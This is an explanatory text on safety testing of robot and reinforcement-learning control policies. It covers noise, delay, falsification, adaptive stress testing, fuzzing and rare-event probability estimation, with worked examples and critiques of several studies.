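Longer failures increased the average travel time in two cases and reduced it in the other two, so the study doesn't show that they are generally worse. They made the results more variable in all four cases. This is expected when the same total outage consists of fewer, longer events, because some runs get several of them and others get none. The networks had also trained with the failures they faced in the test, so the results are weak evidence of how a controller would handle its first long failure in use.

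### What a delay costs

At 2 m/s, the warehouse robot travels 0.4 m during a 0.2-second delay. In the earlier braking example, the robot took 0.15 seconds to react, the most its claim allows, and stopped 0.45 m from a person on a dry floor in bright light. If an overloaded computer adds 0.2 seconds, the robot stops 0.05 m away. On a damp floor in bright light, or on a dry floor in dim light, it now hits the person.

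Delay can also make a feedback loop unstable, because the corrections arrive too late and push the machine past its target. A delay of d seconds adds 360 × f × d degrees of phase lag to a signal that oscillates f times per second. If a loop has a phase margin of 60 degrees and a critical frequency of one oscillation per second, the 0.2-second delay adds 72 degrees of lag and makes the loop unstable. The limit for this loop is a delay of 0.167 seconds.

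The average delay is a poor basis for a test. A computer that usually responds in 100 ms but sometimes takes 350 ms may average well below the 150 ms limit, even though the slow responses cause the collisions. The tester should replay the logged delays in their original order, since slow responses often come in clusters, and add some cases at the longest delay the system permits.

### CORE-RL's map of acceptable noise

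GS and colleagues designed an acceptance test for a customer who buys a policy and can only send it observations and receive actions. They ran the test in three environments from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks that penalize unsafe behavior. A car drives to goals in SafetyCar, a simpler robot does the same in SafetyPointGoal, and a four-legged robot runs under a speed limit in SafetyAnt.

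GS and colleagues used four training algorithms. PPO and TRPO train a network by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, and limit how much each update changes it. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a penalty for safety costs and increase its weight while the costs remain above a limit. Each algorithm produced one network for each of the three environments, for a total of 12. They ran each network for 10,000 episodes at every noise setting.

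An episode counts as a failure if the robot does not complete the task or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget of 100:

F = 1 if the goal is not met or Σcₜ > 100, and F = 0 otherwise

A network passes the test at a given setting if the upper bound on its failure probability is at most 5%. GS and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson bounds, corrected so that the bounds in one grid of settings all hold simultaneously with 90% confidence.

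Without noise, only two of the 12 networks passed. The test rejected the SafetyCar PPO network described earlier, which never failed its task but often exceeded the safety budget. Only the three networks trained with TRPO-Lagrangian passed at any setting. The table shows their failure rates with Gaussian noise, with accepted settings in bold.

| Action noise | Observation noise | SafetyAnt | SafetyCar | SafetyPointGoal |
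|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | **0.8%** | 4.6% | **2.9%** |
| 5% | 0 | 13.1% | **4.4%** | **3.1%** |
| 10% | 0 | 36.0% | **4.4%** | **3.0%** |
| 0 | 5% | 92.0% | 74.1% | 38.9% |
| 0 | 10% | 92.0% | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 92.5% | 84.2% | 68.2% |

Observation noise was far more harmful than action noise. One likely reason is that these networks choose each action from the current observation alone, so they can't average out the noise over time. The robots' motion smooths some of the resulting action errors, but evidently not enough.

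The SafetyAnt results show why safety failures and task failures belong in one score. The PPO network broke the speed limit too often in 97.5% of episodes without noise and in none with 5% observation noise, but its task failures rose from 15.6% to 85.7%. The robot probably kept to the limit because it could no longer run properly. On a score that measured only safety, the policy would seem to improve with noise.

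In the SafetyCar column, the network oddly passes with action noise and fails without it. Its failure rates of 4.60%, 4.44% and 4.35% are too close together for 10,000 episodes to separate, but their upper bounds fall on either side of 5%. A rejection here means only that the test could not show a failure probability below 5%, so this part of the map's boundary reflects sampling error and is not evidence about tolerance to noise.

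### Delay, physics and layout in the same test

GS and colleagues also changed the timing and the physics in SafetyCar. Their detailed results do not support their claim that the TRPO-Lagrangian network is unreliable under delay. The network passed at seven of the nine settings with a delay, and its failure rate fell slightly, from 4.6% to 4.2%, when they delayed its actions by five time steps. The PPO network's safety violations fell from 19.5% to 12.4% with the same delay. The TRPO-Lagrangian network's average reward also fell, from 23.4 to 18.6, so the delayed car made less progress and may have met fewer hazards.

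Changing mass and friction by 25% had little effect. The TRPO-Lagrangian network's failure rate stayed between 4.6% and 5.3%, and the PPO network's between 18% and 22%. New layouts raised the PPO network's failure rate much more, to 90.9% with the change labelled "mild" and 68.3% with the one labelled "hard". Without noise, all four networks did worse on the mild change than on the hard one, so the labels do not match the layouts' difficulty.

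### What the percentages mean

The 10,000 episodes per setting make the failure rates precise for these 12 networks, but the rates aren't enough to tell which algorithm is better because each network has only one training seed.

The noise percentages are relative to each variable's full range, not to a real sensor's error. For a laser that measures up to 10 m, 5% would be 0.5 m, about 17 times the delivery robot's limit of 3 cm. A network that fails at that level might still work with a real machine's sensors. The Gaussian and uniform observation noise started at 5%, so the results also don't show how much noise below that level the networks could tolerate. A customer would need noise levels in physical units, including several near the actual sensor's accuracy.

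In *MSK-Bench*, Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested policies for a simulated human body with 416 muscles at observation noise levels of 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10%. They summarised the results by the area under the curve of success against noise. This area is convenient for ranking policies but can hide the information that a safety claim needs. Suppose one policy succeeds in 100%, 100% and 0% of episodes at noise levels of 0, 5 and 10%, and another in 100%, 75% and 50%. Both have an area of 75%, but at 5% noise only the second policy fails, in a quarter of episodes.

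GS and colleagues ran both Gaussian and uniform noise at levels of 5% and 10%, but did not define the width of either. If the level is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and the largest possible value of the uniform noise, the two don't have equal variance. Uniform noise between −k and k has a standard deviation of k/√3, so the 10% setting would have a standard deviation of only 5.8%. The task failure rates in SafetyCar fit this reading:

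| Network | Uniform 5% (2.9%) | Gaussian 5% (5%) | Uniform 10% (5.8%) | Gaussian 10% (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 58.9% | 70.1% | 73.3% | 80.7% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 73.8% | 83.1% | 84.1% | 87.8% |
| TRPO | 50.0% | 71.4% | 75.8% | 82.9% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 49.9% | 69.2% | 72.9% | 80.1% |

The figures in brackets are the standard deviations under this assumption. For every network, failures increase with the standard deviation, and 10% uniform noise causes slightly more of them than 5% Gaussian noise. The Gaussian settings were therefore probably harder because the noise was larger, and the comparison gives no evidence that the shape of the distribution matters.

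The safety budget also has a large influence. Training aimed to keep the safety cost at 25, while the test allowed 100 per episode. For the SafetyCar network, GS and colleagues report an average upper bound of 5.2% with a budget of 100 and 46% with a budget of 25, over a grid of small disturbances that barely affected the network. Many episodes can exceed the training limit even when the average cost is close to it, so the customer has to decide how much safety cost to allow in a single episode before looking at the results.

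Their lower bounds on average reward are much less informative. In SafetyCar without noise, the TRPO-Lagrangian network's average reward was 23.4, but the lower bound was −277. The formula depends on the full range of possible rewards, which the published figures imply is about 20,000. A useful bound would need a narrower range that the tester can justify.

### Occlusion, pose noise and delay in LIBERO-MOR

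*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language-action policies under disturbances, many of them expressed in centimetres, degrees and time steps. It tested seven policies on the 40 LIBERO tasks with 22 kinds of change, each at three strengths. With five seeds per task, each policy ran 13,200 altered episodes and 200 unaltered ones.

Their robustness ratio is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the success rate without changes, which can differ from the share of original successes that remain. If a policy succeeds in 80 of 100 unaltered episodes, and a change turns 20 of those successes into failures and 10 failures into successes, the ratio is 70/80 = 87.5%, although only 75% of the original successes remain. The ratio also doesn't show how often the policy succeeded originally, so both success rates belong next to it.

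| Change | Three strengths | π0.5 (97.0% unaltered) | OpenVLA-OFT (92.5% unaltered) | Average ratio, seven policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the camera image hidden | 10, 20, 40% of the image | 62.0, 45.0, 21.5% | 41.5, 17.5, 7.5% | 32.7% |
| Noise in the reported gripper pose | 1, 3, 5 cm and 5, 10, 15 degrees | 68.5, 48.0, 31.0% | 52.0, 24.0, 11.5% | 39.1% |
| Delayed actions | 1, 3, 5 time steps | 72.5, 63.5, 35.0% | 59.0, 44.0, 14.5% | 47.7% |
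| Actions replaced by zero | Probability of 5, 10, 20% | 73.5, 76.5, 72.5% | 64.5, 70.0, 64.0% | 70.2% |

Occlusion, which hides part of the image, had the lowest average ratio of all 22 changes, followed by pose noise. Delay did more harm than dropped actions for every policy, probably because a dropped action causes a brief error that the next action can correct, whereas a delay affects every action.

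The results for π0.5 also show that wrong readings can harm a policy's performance more than missing ones. When Chen and colleagues replaced all readings of the arm's own state with zeros, π0.5 succeeded in 70.5% of episodes, compared with 31.0% under the strongest pose noise. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 6.5% with zeroed readings, so testers can't assume that one kind of sensor fault is generally milder than another.

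Rapidly changing disturbances can also be harder for a policy to handle than constant ones. π0.5 succeeded in 23.5% of episodes when the camera shook by up to 8.4 degrees, and in 46.0% when the camera had a constant offset of up to 10 degrees. The comparison is rough because the camera's sideways movement also differed, but it fits the earlier calculation, in which rapidly changing noise caused the largest errors in speed estimates.

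The ratios probably exaggerate the harm, because even changes that should be almost harmless reduced success sharply. Saving the camera images as JPEGs at quality 90, a barely visible change, lowered π0.5's success from 97.0% to 74.5%. Image noise of 1% and a 10% change in lighting each lowered it to 74.0%. Such similar results suggest that the altered and unaltered episodes also differed in some way unrelated to the change being tested.

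One possible cause is the limit of 220 time steps per episode, which may be too short for many tasks in the Long suite. If it had affected only the altered episodes, each policy could have lost up to a quarter of its successes, which would lower a 97% success rate to as low as about 73%. This is a guess, since Chen and colleagues give one limit for the whole protocol. The time limit also can't be the full explanation, because π0.5 succeeded in 93.0% of episodes with five extra objects on the table. Results for each suite would help find the cause.

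Until then, comparisons between strengths of the same change are more reliable than the ratios. π0.5 scored only about two points lower with a one-step action delay than with lightly compressed images, while a five-step delay lowered its score by nearly 40 points. This is good evidence that long delays are harmful, but the 47.7% average ratio is not a reliable estimate of how much success a policy retains under delay.

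### Random and adversarial noise

Testing with random noise can estimate how often a policy fails if the noise model matches real use, but it is a poor way to find failures that require an unlikely sequence of errors. If a sensor takes 20 readings per second and each error is independent and equally likely to be high or low, the chance that all 100 readings in a given five seconds are too high is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. A sensor with a high bias reads too high all the time, and no realistic number of episodes with independent noise would show how the robot behaves with that bias.

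Adversarial noise covers such cases because the tester can choose the most harmful error at every step within a stated limit. With a 3 cm limit, for example, the tester can choose a constant bias of 3 cm. A collision under attack proves that errors within the limit can cause one. The attack's success rate is not a failure probability, though, because the test doesn't measure how likely those errors are, and they may follow patterns that no real sensor would produce, such as separate errors in every pixel that change with the robot's position.

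A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety, because a better attack might have succeeded. In GS and colleagues' SafetyCar tests, "adversarial" observation noise of up to 6% left the PPO network's failure rate at about 20%, almost the same as without noise, while uniform noise at the 5% setting raised it to 64.8%. If both limits use the same scale, the attack could have used the 5% uniform noise and done at least as much damage, so it was far from the worst case. GS and colleagues also describe no method for choosing harmful errors, so the attack's results don't support a claim of robustness to adversarial noise.

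A basic check is therefore to compare an attack with random noise of the same size. The attack fails if it does less damage than the noise. Another simple baseline holds each sensor's error constant at one end of its range, which gives only 2³ = 8 combinations to run for three sensors. Stronger attacks search over whole sequences of disturbances, but even they can't show that no error within ±3 cm can cause a collision. For that, the company would need a mathematical proof that covers every possible sequence.

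## Searching for failures

Suppose the delivery robot hits a person only when five independent conditions coincide, each in the worst tenth of its range: a slippery floor, a heavy load, dim light, a slow computer and a fast walker. That combination occurs once in 100,000 deliveries, so the company would need to run about 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the collision. A warehouse with 1,000 deliveries a day would have this collision about every three months. Random episodes are even less likely to find failures that need an unlikely sequence of sensor errors, such as 100 high readings in a row.

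A search uses the results of earlier episodes to choose the conditions of the next one. Pass/fail results give little guidance because nearly every episode passes. A numerical margin, such as the smallest distance between the robot and a person, shows which of two passing episodes came closer to failure, so the search can continue from that episode's conditions.

### Falsification

Falsification is the search for a counterexample, meaning conditions under which the policy breaks a stated requirement. The requirement has to be precise enough for a program to check. Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. If a person steps out 2 m ahead of the robot at time zero, the requirement might be

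φ = ◇[0,1] (v ≤ 0.5) ∧ □[0,10] (d ≥ 0.2)

The symbol ◇ means "at some time in the interval", □ means "at every time in the interval" and ∧ means "and". The robot's speed v must fall to 0.5 m/s or less within one second, and its distance d from the person must stay at 0.2 m or more for ten seconds.

To calculate the margin, a program replaces each inequality with the amount by which the robot meets it. It then takes the largest value over time for ◇, the smallest over time for □ and the smaller of the two results for ∧:

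ρ = min( max over 0–1 s of (0.5 − v), min over 0–10 s of (d − 0.2) )

A negative ρ means the robot broke the requirement. Researchers call ρ the "robustness" of a run, though it describes only one episode. An optimizer changes the conditions to make ρ as small as possible.

Suppose the robot travels at 2 m/s and brakes gently to keep its box from toppling. It slows by 2.0 m/s² when empty and by 1.7 m/s² with a 40 kg load, and its delay is between 50 and 150 ms. With a 20 kg load and a 100 ms delay, its speed after one second is 2 − 1.85 × 0.9 = 0.335 m/s, so the speed margin is 0.165 m/s. A simple optimizer could change one condition at a time and keep each change that lowers ρ.

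| Episode | Load | Delay | Speed margin | Distance margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 kg | 100 ms | 0.165 m/s | 0.52 m |
| 2 | 30 kg | 100 ms | 0.098 m/s | 0.47 m |
| 3 | 30 kg | 125 ms | 0.053 m/s | 0.42 m |
| 4 | 40 kg | 125 ms | −0.013 m/s | 0.37 m |

The fourth episode breaks the speed requirement. If loads and delays were instead drawn uniformly at random from their ranges, about 3.5% of episodes would fail, and finding the first failure would take 29 episodes on average. The advantage of a search usually grows with the number of conditions. The example has a weakness, because ρ compares metres per second with metres. A tester should first divide each margin by a typical value, or the requirement with the smaller numbers will dominate the search.

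An optimizer can also stop at a local minimum, where every small change raises the margin even though a failure exists elsewhere. Starting from several places reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Formal verification can prove that a mathematical model of the system has no failures, but it becomes impractical for large systems. Falsification can't prove that no failure exists, but it needs only a simulator, so it works on much larger systems.

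### Adaptive stress testing

The optimizer above chose two fixed conditions, but many failures depend on what happens at each step, such as a pedestrian's changes of direction. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for searching these sequences of events. It looks for the most likely failure, because some failure is nearly always possible. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment.

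The method treats the simulator as a decision process with an adversary, a program that chooses disturbances:

1. The simulator starts an episode with the tested policy in control of the machine.
2. At each time step, the adversary chooses a disturbance x, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's acceleration.
3. The simulator advances one step. It reports how likely that disturbance was, whether a failure occurred and how close the episode came to one.
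4. The adversary receives a reward and uses it to choose better disturbances in later episodes.

The reward has three cases:

R = R_E if the episode ends in failure
R = −(miss distance) if it ends without failure
R = log p(x | s) at every other step

Here p(x | s) is the probability density of the disturbance in state s. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among sequences that end in failure, the most likely one gets the highest total reward. A sequence with a likelihood of 10⁻⁶ reduces the adversary's reward by 13.8 points, and one with 10⁻⁹ reduces it by 20.7. The failure reward has to outweigh this penalty. If the disturbances that cause a collision carry a penalty 50 points larger than ordinary ones, and a collision improves the final reward by only 20, the adversary gets a higher total reward by not causing the collision.

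Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to choose the disturbances. The search stores the sequences it has tried as branches of a tree. At each branching point, it either adds a new disturbance or picks the known one with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n)

where Q is the average reward that followed the disturbance, N is the number of visits to that point and n is the number of times the search has tried the disturbance there. The second term favours disturbances that the search has rarely tried, and c sets its weight. On reaching a new point, the search completes the episode with random disturbances and updates the averages along the path.

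Reinforcement learning can replace tree search. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained a neural network as the adversary and gave it the starting conditions as an input. One network could then cover cars starting anywhere from 26 to 44 m from a crosswalk, whereas the earlier method needed a new search for each starting condition.

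The "most likely" failure that either solver finds is only as realistic as the disturbance model. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene and can converge to a local optimum.

### Near collisions between simulated aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The software was a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't see. The adversary therefore chose a random seed at each step, which determined how the pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction. The search returned to earlier points by replaying the seeds. A failure was a near mid-air collision, with two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

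The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations per encounter. With three aircraft and 1,000 iterations, it found them in 25 of 100. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found none in the same computing time.

Several failures happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. The instruction to climb then sent the lower aircraft towards the other one. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting coordination messages and followed the same climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

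The 18% is not the probability of a near collision. Lee and colleagues cite an evaluation of a later version on about 6 million simulated encounters, in which that probability was 0.017%. The searches left out some possible causes of failure, because the simulated sensors had no noise and the simulated pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay.

### Comparing two systems

A differential search looks for conditions in which a new system fails and an older one does not. It runs two simulators with the same seeds, rewards the adversary for a failure of the new system and penalises it for a failure of the old one.

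Lee and colleagues used this method to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. They searched 2,700 encounters with 3,000 iterations each and kept the ten best sequences from each encounter. ACAS X alone failed in 28 sequences from 10 encounters. When they reversed the roles, TCAS alone failed in 39 sequences from 22 encounters. The encounter counts are the better basis for comparison because sequences from the same encounter are often similar. ACAS X also had fewer near collisions overall in ordinary random simulations.

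The result also shows that a safer system can have new weaknesses. ACAS X gives fewer unnecessary alerts partly because it waits longer to alert, which sometimes leaves too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. The warehouse company could use the same method to look for collisions that release 3.3 causes and release 3.2 avoids.

### Unavoidable accidents and repeated failures

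An adversary that controls pedestrians can make one walk into a stationary car. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) found that the original reward mostly produced collisions of this kind, in which the car was not at fault.

Their remedy used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for how a driver should respond once a situation becomes dangerous. The adversary earned the full reward only for collisions in which the car had broken these rules. In most of the resulting collisions, the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the episode. In one, sensor noise kept it from stopping for a pedestrian directly ahead. The results depend on the numbers in the rules, such as the braking force expected of the car, so the tester has to justify those too.

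Searches also tend to find the same failure repeatedly, because a strategy that works once keeps earning a high reward. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, Corso and colleagues added a reward for failures whose paths differed from those already found. They ran the search with and without this reward for the same number of iterations and kept 25 failures from each.

| Type of failure | Original reward | With diversity reward |
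|---|---|---|
| Car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Pedestrian gets too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

The diversity reward revealed two types of failure that the original search had missed. It didn't solve the problem of unavoidable accidents, which probably still made up much of the middle row.

### Failures that exist only in the simulator

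A search can also find failures that are caused by errors in the simulator. If simulated tyres lose grip too easily, the search may find many skids that would never happen on a real floor. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) identifies the balance between exposing failures and keeping scenarios plausible as the central challenge for these methods.

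Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first searched for failures in a fast, low-fidelity simulator and then looked for similar ones in a high-fidelity simulator. Their method starts the high-fidelity simulator a few steps before the collision found in the low-fidelity one and trains an adversary to cause it from there. It then moves the starting point back in stages until the adversary can cause a collision from the beginning. If five consecutive stages produce no collision, the method rejects the failure as an error of the low-fidelity simulator.

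| Difference between the simulators | Cheap steps | Detailed steps | Detailed steps without the cheap search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time step of 0.5 s or 0.1 s | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Simple or realistic perception | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

In the time-step case, the two stages together took slightly more steps than a direct search, so the method saves computing time only if first-stage steps take less computation than detailed ones. With NVIDIA's detailed DriveSim simulator, the method took 265,450 first-stage steps and then found a collision in 4,060 detailed steps, which took 10 hours.

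Koren and colleagues point out that some failures may have no counterpart in the less detailed simulator, and starting from failures found there can steer the search away from them. The detailed simulator may also be wrong, so a failure found this way still needs checking against the real machine.

### Automated searches in 2026

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, is a related method from software testing that generates many inputs automatically, often by changing earlier ones. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five fuzzing methods with random testing. They ran each method five times in each of three simulated environments, for 12 hours each time. The table shows the averages for a driving policy in CARLA. Crashes here include failing to reach the destination in time.

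| Method | Episodes | Crashes | Share of episodes | Groups of similar crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,377 | 157 | 6.6% | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 1,909 | 291 | 15.2% | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2,175 | 195 | 9.0% | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2,380 | 188 | 7.9% | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2,217 | 140 | 6.3% | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2,067 | 77 | 3.8% | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes but the fewest groups. Its count varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 55% of the average. In the two simpler environments, random testing found more crashes than every method except MDPFuzz, partly because it ran more episodes in the same time. A new search method therefore needs to be compared with random testing over the same running time.

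To exclude impossible tasks, Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded under the same conditions. This check also discards avoidable crashes that happen to both policies.

In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) searched for failures of four vision-language-action policies on a simple task, picking up one of seven objects. They ran each search ten times, with 200 scenes per run. After each scene, they retrained a small model to predict failure from the object, its position and its orientation. For the next scene, they chose one where the model predicted failure or one that differed from earlier scenes.

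| Policy | Failures with random scenes | Failures with the best guided search |
|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 60.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 65.3% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 97.5% |

For GR00T-N1.6, the guided search found about 131 failures per 200 scenes, compared with 71 for random scenes. Kanwal and colleagues describe this as a drop in the success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%, but both tests used the same policy and differed only in how the scenes were chosen. Neither test measures how often the policy would fail in use. To estimate that from a guided search, the tester would have to reweight the results by how often each condition occurs.

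These failures were also common enough for random testing to find. A few dozen random scenes would be enough to reject a claim that GR00T-N1.6 fails at most 1% of the time. The guided search is more useful for finding which objects and positions cause failures.

Spreading the scenes evenly, without a model to predict failures, hardly helped, producing a 36.5% failure rate for GR00T-N1.6. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends even spreading as a fallback when the tester doesn't know where failures lie. Even spreading should help more when failures are rare and form connected regions.

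Other work addresses tasks for which a correct result is hard to define. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) describes tests that compare a robot's movements under related inputs. For example, a robot picking up an apple should move in much the same way after the wall's colour changes slightly. A large difference is a sign of a fault, even if nobody has defined the ideal movement.

### What a found failure refutes

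One collision would refute a claim that the delivery robot never collides in its operational domain, provided that the conditions lie inside the domain and the simulator reproduces the collision accurately. The claim for release 3.2 allows one collision per 1,000 deliveries, so refuting it requires the company to estimate how often the conditions occur and how often they lead to a collision. If damp floors and dim light coincide in 1% of deliveries and the robot collides in half of those, the rate is at least 5 per 1,000 and the claim is false.

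If a person walks into the parked robot, the policy is not at fault, but any contact with a person counts as a failure under this claim. The company should exclude such unavoidable accidents when it looks for faults to fix, and include them when it judges the claim.

### When a search finds nothing

In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) apply adaptive stress testing to ship collision avoidance, with an adversary that steers several other ships at once. In their account, a system counts as safe if a finite search finds no failure, or if its estimated failure probability is low enough. The first criterion is too weak, because a poor search can miss failures.

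In the aircraft study, the search found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, and Lee and colleagues say it is uncertain whether none was possible or the search missed it. When they gave the search more computing time, it found near collisions in more of the encounters, so some of the shorter searches had missed one. Kang and colleagues found that different methods rarely discovered crashes from the same starting points. If one method finds no failures, that is therefore weak evidence that another would find none.

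A search that finds no failures is informative only if the tester knows its power, which is the chance that it would find a failure if one existed. Testers can estimate power by planting faults. The warehouse company could make 20 altered copies of the robot's software, each with a known fault that causes a collision only in rare conditions, and run the same search on each copy with the same budget. If the search finds 12 of the 20 faults, its estimated power is 60%, with a one-sided 95% lower bound of 39%.

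Suppose that before the search, the company puts the chance of such a fault in the real software at 50%. If the search has power w and finds nothing, the chance falls to (1 − w)/(2 − w).

| Power of the search | Chance of a fault after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 95% | 5% |

These figures apply only to faults that resemble the planted ones. If the planted faults are easier to find than real ones, the test overestimates the search's ability to find real faults, so the company should include real faults from earlier releases and keep all the test faults secret from the people who tune the search. The search also has to vary the conditions that trigger a fault. If it changes only friction and lighting, it can't find a collision that happens when the laser loses 20 readings in a row, however long it runs.

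## Estimating the probability of rare failures

A search can show that the delivery robot hits something under certain conditions, but the claim for release 3.2 limits how often it may do so. To check the claim, the tester has to estimate a probability. Let X stand for everything that varies between episodes, such as friction, load and sensor errors, and let P₀ be its distribution. A safety measure f(X), such as the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle, is low in dangerous episodes. The target is

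p = P₀(f(X) ≤ γ)

where γ is the threshold for failure. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used this definition for self-driving cars. They preferred it to asking whether a car can ever crash, because other drivers can cause crashes under any policy.

### The cost of plain sampling

Plain Monte Carlo draws N episodes from P₀ and uses the share that fail as its estimate. Each episode counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, so the variance of the average is p(1 − p)/N. Dividing the standard deviation by p gives the relative error ε:

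ε = √((1 − p)/(pN)), so N = (1 − p)/(pε²)

Estimating a failure probability p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100/p episodes, enough to see about 100 failures. A probability of 1 in 1,000 takes 100,000 episodes. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, which takes 10¹¹ episodes. A failure-free test needs fewer episodes, about 3/p, because it shows only that the probability is below a limit, not how far below.

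### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the conditions from another distribution, q, in which failures are common, and corrects for the change. If p₀ is the density of P₀, then

p = ∫ 1{fail} p₀(x) dx = ∫ 1{fail} [p₀(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

Each episode x has a weight w(x) = p₀(x)/q(x). To estimate the probability of failure, the tester adds up the weights of the failed episodes and divides by the total number of episodes, N. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated tests, as long as q can produce every failure that P₀ can.

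Suppose the delivery robot misjudges its sideways position by an amount that stays constant during a delivery. The error is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3 cm, and the robot scrapes a shelf if the error exceeds 12 cm. Let X be the error divided by its standard deviation, so that X is a standard normal variable and failure means X > 4. The probability of failure is about 3.2 in 100,000, so plain sampling needs about 3.2 million episodes to estimate it with a relative error of 10%.

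Now let the tester draw X from a normal distribution centred at 4, with the same standard deviation. About half the episodes fail, and each failure has the weight e^(8 − 4x). A failure at x = 4 counts as 0.00034 of a failure, and one at x = 4.5 as 0.00005. The required number of episodes is

N = (E[w² × 1{fail}]/p² − 1)/ε²

where E is the average under q. Here the average of the squared weights is e¹⁶ × P₀(X > 8), and the bracket comes to about 4.5, so 450 episodes are enough.

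The choice of centre matters a great deal:

| Centre of q | Share of episodes that fail | Episodes needed for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 0.003% | 3.2 million |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5,300 |
| 4 | 50% | 450 |
| 6 | 97.7% | 3,200 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 1.1 million |

With the sampler centred at 8, nearly every episode fails, but most of these failures are far less likely under P₀ than failures just above 4. About 89% of the failure probability lies between 4 and 4.5, where the sampler puts only 1 in 5,000 of its episodes. A test of 450 episodes has a 91% chance of drawing none from that range, and its estimate would then average about a tenth of the true value. If one episode fell in that range, its large weight would dominate the estimate.

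Arief, Bai and colleagues warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) that producing more failures does not by itself improve the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in estimating how often language models produce rare outputs.

Changing conditions that are irrelevant to the failure also makes the weights uneven, because the weight of an episode is the product of the ratios for all its disturbances. Suppose the sampler centred at 4 also shifts 50 irrelevant disturbances by 0.3 standard deviations each. This multiplies the average squared weight by e^(50 × 0.09), or about 90, and raises the required number of episodes from 450 to about 50,000. Long episodes with a disturbance at every time step are therefore difficult. Corso and colleagues train a neural network to choose each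 disturbance based on the current state.

### The cross-entropy method

The ideal sampler would produce only failures, in the proportions in which they occur under P₀. Every weight would then equal p, and a single episode would give the exact answer. But a tester would have to know p to calculate those weights. The cross-entropy method looks for a good approximation within a chosen family of distributions, such as normal distributions with different means:

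1. Draw episodes from the current sampler, starting with P₀.
2. Keep the most dangerous share, often between 1% and 20%. If more than this share already fail, keep all the failures.
3. Fit the sampler to the kept episodes, weighting each by p₀/q.
4. Repeat until the sampler produces enough failures, then draw new episodes for the final estimate.

In the shelf example, with large samples and a share of 10%, the method takes three rounds.

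| Round | Centre of the sampler | Episodes kept | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | X above 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | X above 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | X above 4 | 4.23 |

The final sampler also needs about 450 episodes for a relative error of 10%. The method's name comes from the fitting step, which minimises a measure of the difference between the sampler and the ideal distribution.

### Multilevel splitting

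Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure using a series of more likely events. The tester runs episodes from P₀, keeps the most dangerous 10%, and makes slightly altered copies that are at least as dangerous as the least dangerous episode kept. The tester repeats the selection and copying with each new set until many episodes fail. The estimated failure probability is the product of the shares kept at each step and the share of the final set that fails.

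The shelf example has levels at 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72, and 31.7% of the episodes beyond the last level fail. The probability of failure is therefore 0.1⁴ × 0.317, or 3.2 in 100,000. If the episodes within each level were independent, estimating this probability with a relative error of 10% would take about 19,000 episodes in total. In practice it takes more simulation, because copies of the same episode resemble each other and making each new copy can take several simulator runs.

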